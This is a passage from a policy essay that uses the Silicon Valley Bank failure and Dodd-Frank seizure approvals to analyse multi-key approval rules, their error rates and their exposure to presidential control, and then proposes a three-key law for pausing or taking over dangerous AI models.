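Silicon Valley Bank's failure also shows that requiring several approvals is no use until somebody starts the process. The Federal Reserve's examiners had reported weaknesses in the bank's management since 2018, but GAO found that they never recommended a formal enforcement action. An existing law required regulators to step in early at weak banks, but its trigger was a bank's capital, which tends to fall only after the trouble is well advanced. GAO had recommended adding earlier warning signs in 2011, but the regulators did not adopt them. An AI law could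 avoid some of this delay by fixing the dates of tests, so that nobody has to decide to begin.

### How more keys change the errors

Suppose three key-holders separately judge each model. Each wrongly approves action against 10% of models below the threshold and wrongly refuses it for 20% of models that have crossed it.

If all three must approve, the chance of acting against a harmless model is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. But all three will approve action against a dangerous model only 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 of the time, or 51.2%, so the government would fail to act against the other 48.8% of dangerous models.

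If any two of the three approvals are enough, exactly two key-holders can approve wrongly in three ways, each with a chance of 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9, for a total of 2.7%. The chance that all three approve wrongly is 0.1%, which brings the total to 2.8%. The same method gives the chance of a miss.

| Rule | False trigger | Missed danger |
|---|---|---|
| One key-holder decides | 10% | 20% |
| Any two of three | 2.8% | 10.4% |
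| All three | 0.1% | 48.8% |

Requiring two of three approvals leads to fewer wrongful actions and fewer missed dangers than relying on one key-holder. Whether to require all three depends on how bad each error is and how many models cross the capability threshold. If half of them do, unanimity is better only if a wrongful action is more than about 14 times as bad as a missed danger. If only 5% do, unanimity is better once a wrongful action is about three-quarters as bad as a missed danger, because most of the models that could be misjudged are harmless.

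### When one person controls several keys

The figure of 0.1% assumes that the key-holders make their mistakes separately. Add a 5% chance that one leader controls all three and wants to take over the company. In that case he always succeeds, so the chance of a false trigger is

0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 100% ≈ 5.1%

This is about 50 times the original figure, and almost all of it comes from the leader's control. Adding more keys hardly helps if he would control those too:

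| Keys, all required | No common control | 1% chance of common control | 5% chance of common control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 1% | 2.0% | 6.0% |
| Three | 0.1% | 1.1% | 5.1% |
| Ten | Almost zero | 1.0% | 5.0% |

Requiring two approvals is safer than requiring ten if the chance that the same person or group controls them all is 1% for the two and 5% for the ten. These percentages are invented, but the pattern does not depend on them. Legislators would therefore do better to ensure that different people appoint, pay and can dismiss the approvers than to add another office under the same president. Honest mistakes can also be shared. If there is a 5% chance that every approver relies on the same broken test, the rate of false triggers cannot fall much below 5%, however many people sign.

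A leader may also control only one key. With the same error rates for the other two key-holders, his chances of success are:

| What the leader wants | Any two of three | All three |
|---|---|---|
| A false trigger | 19% | 1% |
| To suppress a true finding | 36% | 100% |

Requiring unanimous approval is a strong defence against a false declaration, but it lets any single approver suppress a finding. No single rule prevents both abuses well, which is a reason to use different rules for different powers.

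### Which Dodd-Frank keys a president can influence

The president can dismiss the treasury secretary at any time. Since the Supreme Court's ruling in *Slaughter*, he can probably dismiss the FDIC's leaders too (Gargano, 2026, *New Supreme Court ruling creates streamlined path for President Trump*).

He has also had influence over the FDIC's approval without firing anyone. A recommendation needs two-thirds of the board, which is four votes when all five seats are filled. But American Banker's *Travis Hill confirmed as FDIC chair* lists only three members: Hill, the comptroller of the currency, Jonathan Gould, and Russell Vought, the acting director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. With three members, two votes are enough, so Gould and Vought, who also runs the White House budget office, could supply the FDIC's approval even if Hill objected.

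By law, the two empty seats cannot go to members of the majority party. American Banker's *Senate Dems press White House to fill vacancies on FDIC, NCUA* reported in June 2026 that the administration had announced no plan to nominate Democrats. Two seats were also empty for about nine months under President Biden, but he then nominated two Republicans, including Hill. Democratic senators have asked Trump to fill the two seats and vacant seats at the SEC, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Senate Democrats urge Trump to fill vacancies at FDIC, SEC* (2026).

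Acting officials weaken this safeguard further. Under the FDIC's rules, an acting comptroller or acting consumer bureau director takes the absent official's seat on the board. Reg Report's *Three-member ‘acting’ FDIC Board makes sweeping proposals on rules for banks* (2025) describes how, in July 2025, all three board members were acting officials and voted unanimously for sweeping changes to bank rules.

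If the firm is a stockbroker, the statute replaces the FDIC's vote with the SEC's, and the president can dismiss the SEC's commissioners as well. If it is an insurer, the director of the Federal Insurance Office must approve instead. That office is part of the Treasury, so the secretary's department then controls two of the required approvals.

The Federal Reserve's approval is much safer from presidential control, because *Cook* left its governors' protection from removal in place. The Federal Reserve's *Division of Board Members* (2026) listed seven governors in May, so a recommendation needed five votes. Trump had appointed three of them. If he removed Lisa Cook and filled her seat, he would have four appointees, one too few. The next term to end is Jerome Powell's, in January 2028, according to Brookings' *Who has to leave the Federal Reserve next*. Even five appointees might not do as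 he asked, since the board's new chairman, Kevin Warsh, presided over a rate rise that Trump opposed.

The president cannot dismiss the judge either, but the judge has only a day to decide two narrow questions. If the treasury secretary and the FDIC both follow the president's wishes, only the Federal Reserve has both the independence and the power to refuse a seizure on its merits.

### A three-key rule for AI

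Suppose a law requires separate approvals from a government testing institute, an outside panel and an elected minister. The institute tests each leading model on a fixed date and reports whether it meets the threshold. The panel runs its own tests, using its own access to the model. The minister decides whether the danger justifies the action, and signs publicly.

The panel has seven members. The government nominates two, the opposition two and the national academy of sciences three. Approval needs five votes, so neither political side can approve a takeover without support from the academy's nominees, or block one that all the other members support.

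The law lets any two key-holders pause the model's release and use for up to 30 days. A takeover needs the approval of all three, and then a judge's consent. At the error rates above, the two-key rule would fail to pause about 10% of dangerous models, while the three-key rule would block a takeover in almost half of such cases, even before a judge considers it. The takeover's higher failure rate may be acceptable for a power so easy to abuse, provided the pause and ordinary regulation deal with most of the danger.

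| | Pause of up to 30 days | Takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Approvals | Any two key-holders | All three, then a judge |
| Deadline | 3 days after the institute's report is due | During the pause: 14 days for the panel, then 7 for the minister and 7 for the judge |
| If the institute misses its deadline | The panel can test the model and order the pause alone | No takeover |
| If the panel is silent | The institute and minister can act, but only once per model | No takeover |
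| If the minister is silent | The institute and panel can act | No takeover; the legislature is told that the minister refused |
| If the judge is silent | Not applicable | No takeover |

Under Dodd-Frank, the seizure goes ahead if the judge doesn't rule in time, whereas under the American AI Security Act a missed deadline lets the developer release its model. Each default guards against one kind of error but invites the opposite abuse. A pause makes it easier to choose a default, because the government can contain much of the danger while it waits. If the panel doesn't decide, that can then safely count as a refusal of the takeover, so a minister gains nothing by keeping the panel from doing its work.

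**A false declaration.** Aldgate, the invented developer, has an owner who funds the opposition. Its model takes control of the test network in nine of 20 attempts, below the threshold of half. The minister dismisses the institute's head, and the replacement falsely reports 13 successes. Approval from the minister and the institute is enough for a pause. The panel then runs 100 attempts, counts 45 successes and refuses its approval, so the minister's takeover fails and the pause ends. Aldgate has lost up to a month of sales, and the minister cannot pause the same model again without the panel's approval.

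The panel's separate tests matter a great deal here. If it had seen only the institute's report, it might have approved the takeover honestly.

**A suppressed finding.** This time the owner is the minister's friend, and the model really does succeed in 13 attempts out of 20. The minister asks the institute to keep its report in draft. When the public test date passes without a published report, the panel tests the model and orders the pause itself. The minister can still refuse the takeover, but he has to give his reasons or let the legislature record his silence. The legislature has the rest of the 30 days to respond. The rules deliberately leave him this choice because voters can remove him if they think he chose badly.

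The design would fail if he persuaded the institute to report nine successes instead of staying silent. The panel could publish its own result, but it would control only one of the required approvals. Letting the panel overrule a negative report would fix this but cause more false alarms. That might be reasonable for a pause of a few days.

Without a rule for vacancies, the minister could change the result by leaving seats empty. The panel should always need five votes, however many members are serving, unlike the FDIC's board, where two vacancies cut the number of votes needed from four to two. But a fixed number creates another risk, because a Senate can stop a commission from acting by refusing to confirm enough members for a quorum, as the Congressional Research Service notes. Each nominating body should therefore name substitutes in advance, who automatically fill any seat that has been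 empty for a week. The law should also bar acting officials and anyone with another government job from the panel.

In the United States, the president could probably dismiss both the institute's head and the cabinet secretary who held the minister's key. The president would then control both keys, and the chance of a false takeover would depend mainly on the panel. At the error rates above, that chance would be about 10% before the judge's review, instead of 0.1%. Nobody knows whether the courts would let a private panel hold a veto, so Congress might have to give the panel's key to the judge and make the panel the judge's advisers. The judge would then need the full three weeks and the panel's own test results, because a judge with 24 hours and only the government's evidence could do little more than check the paperwork.
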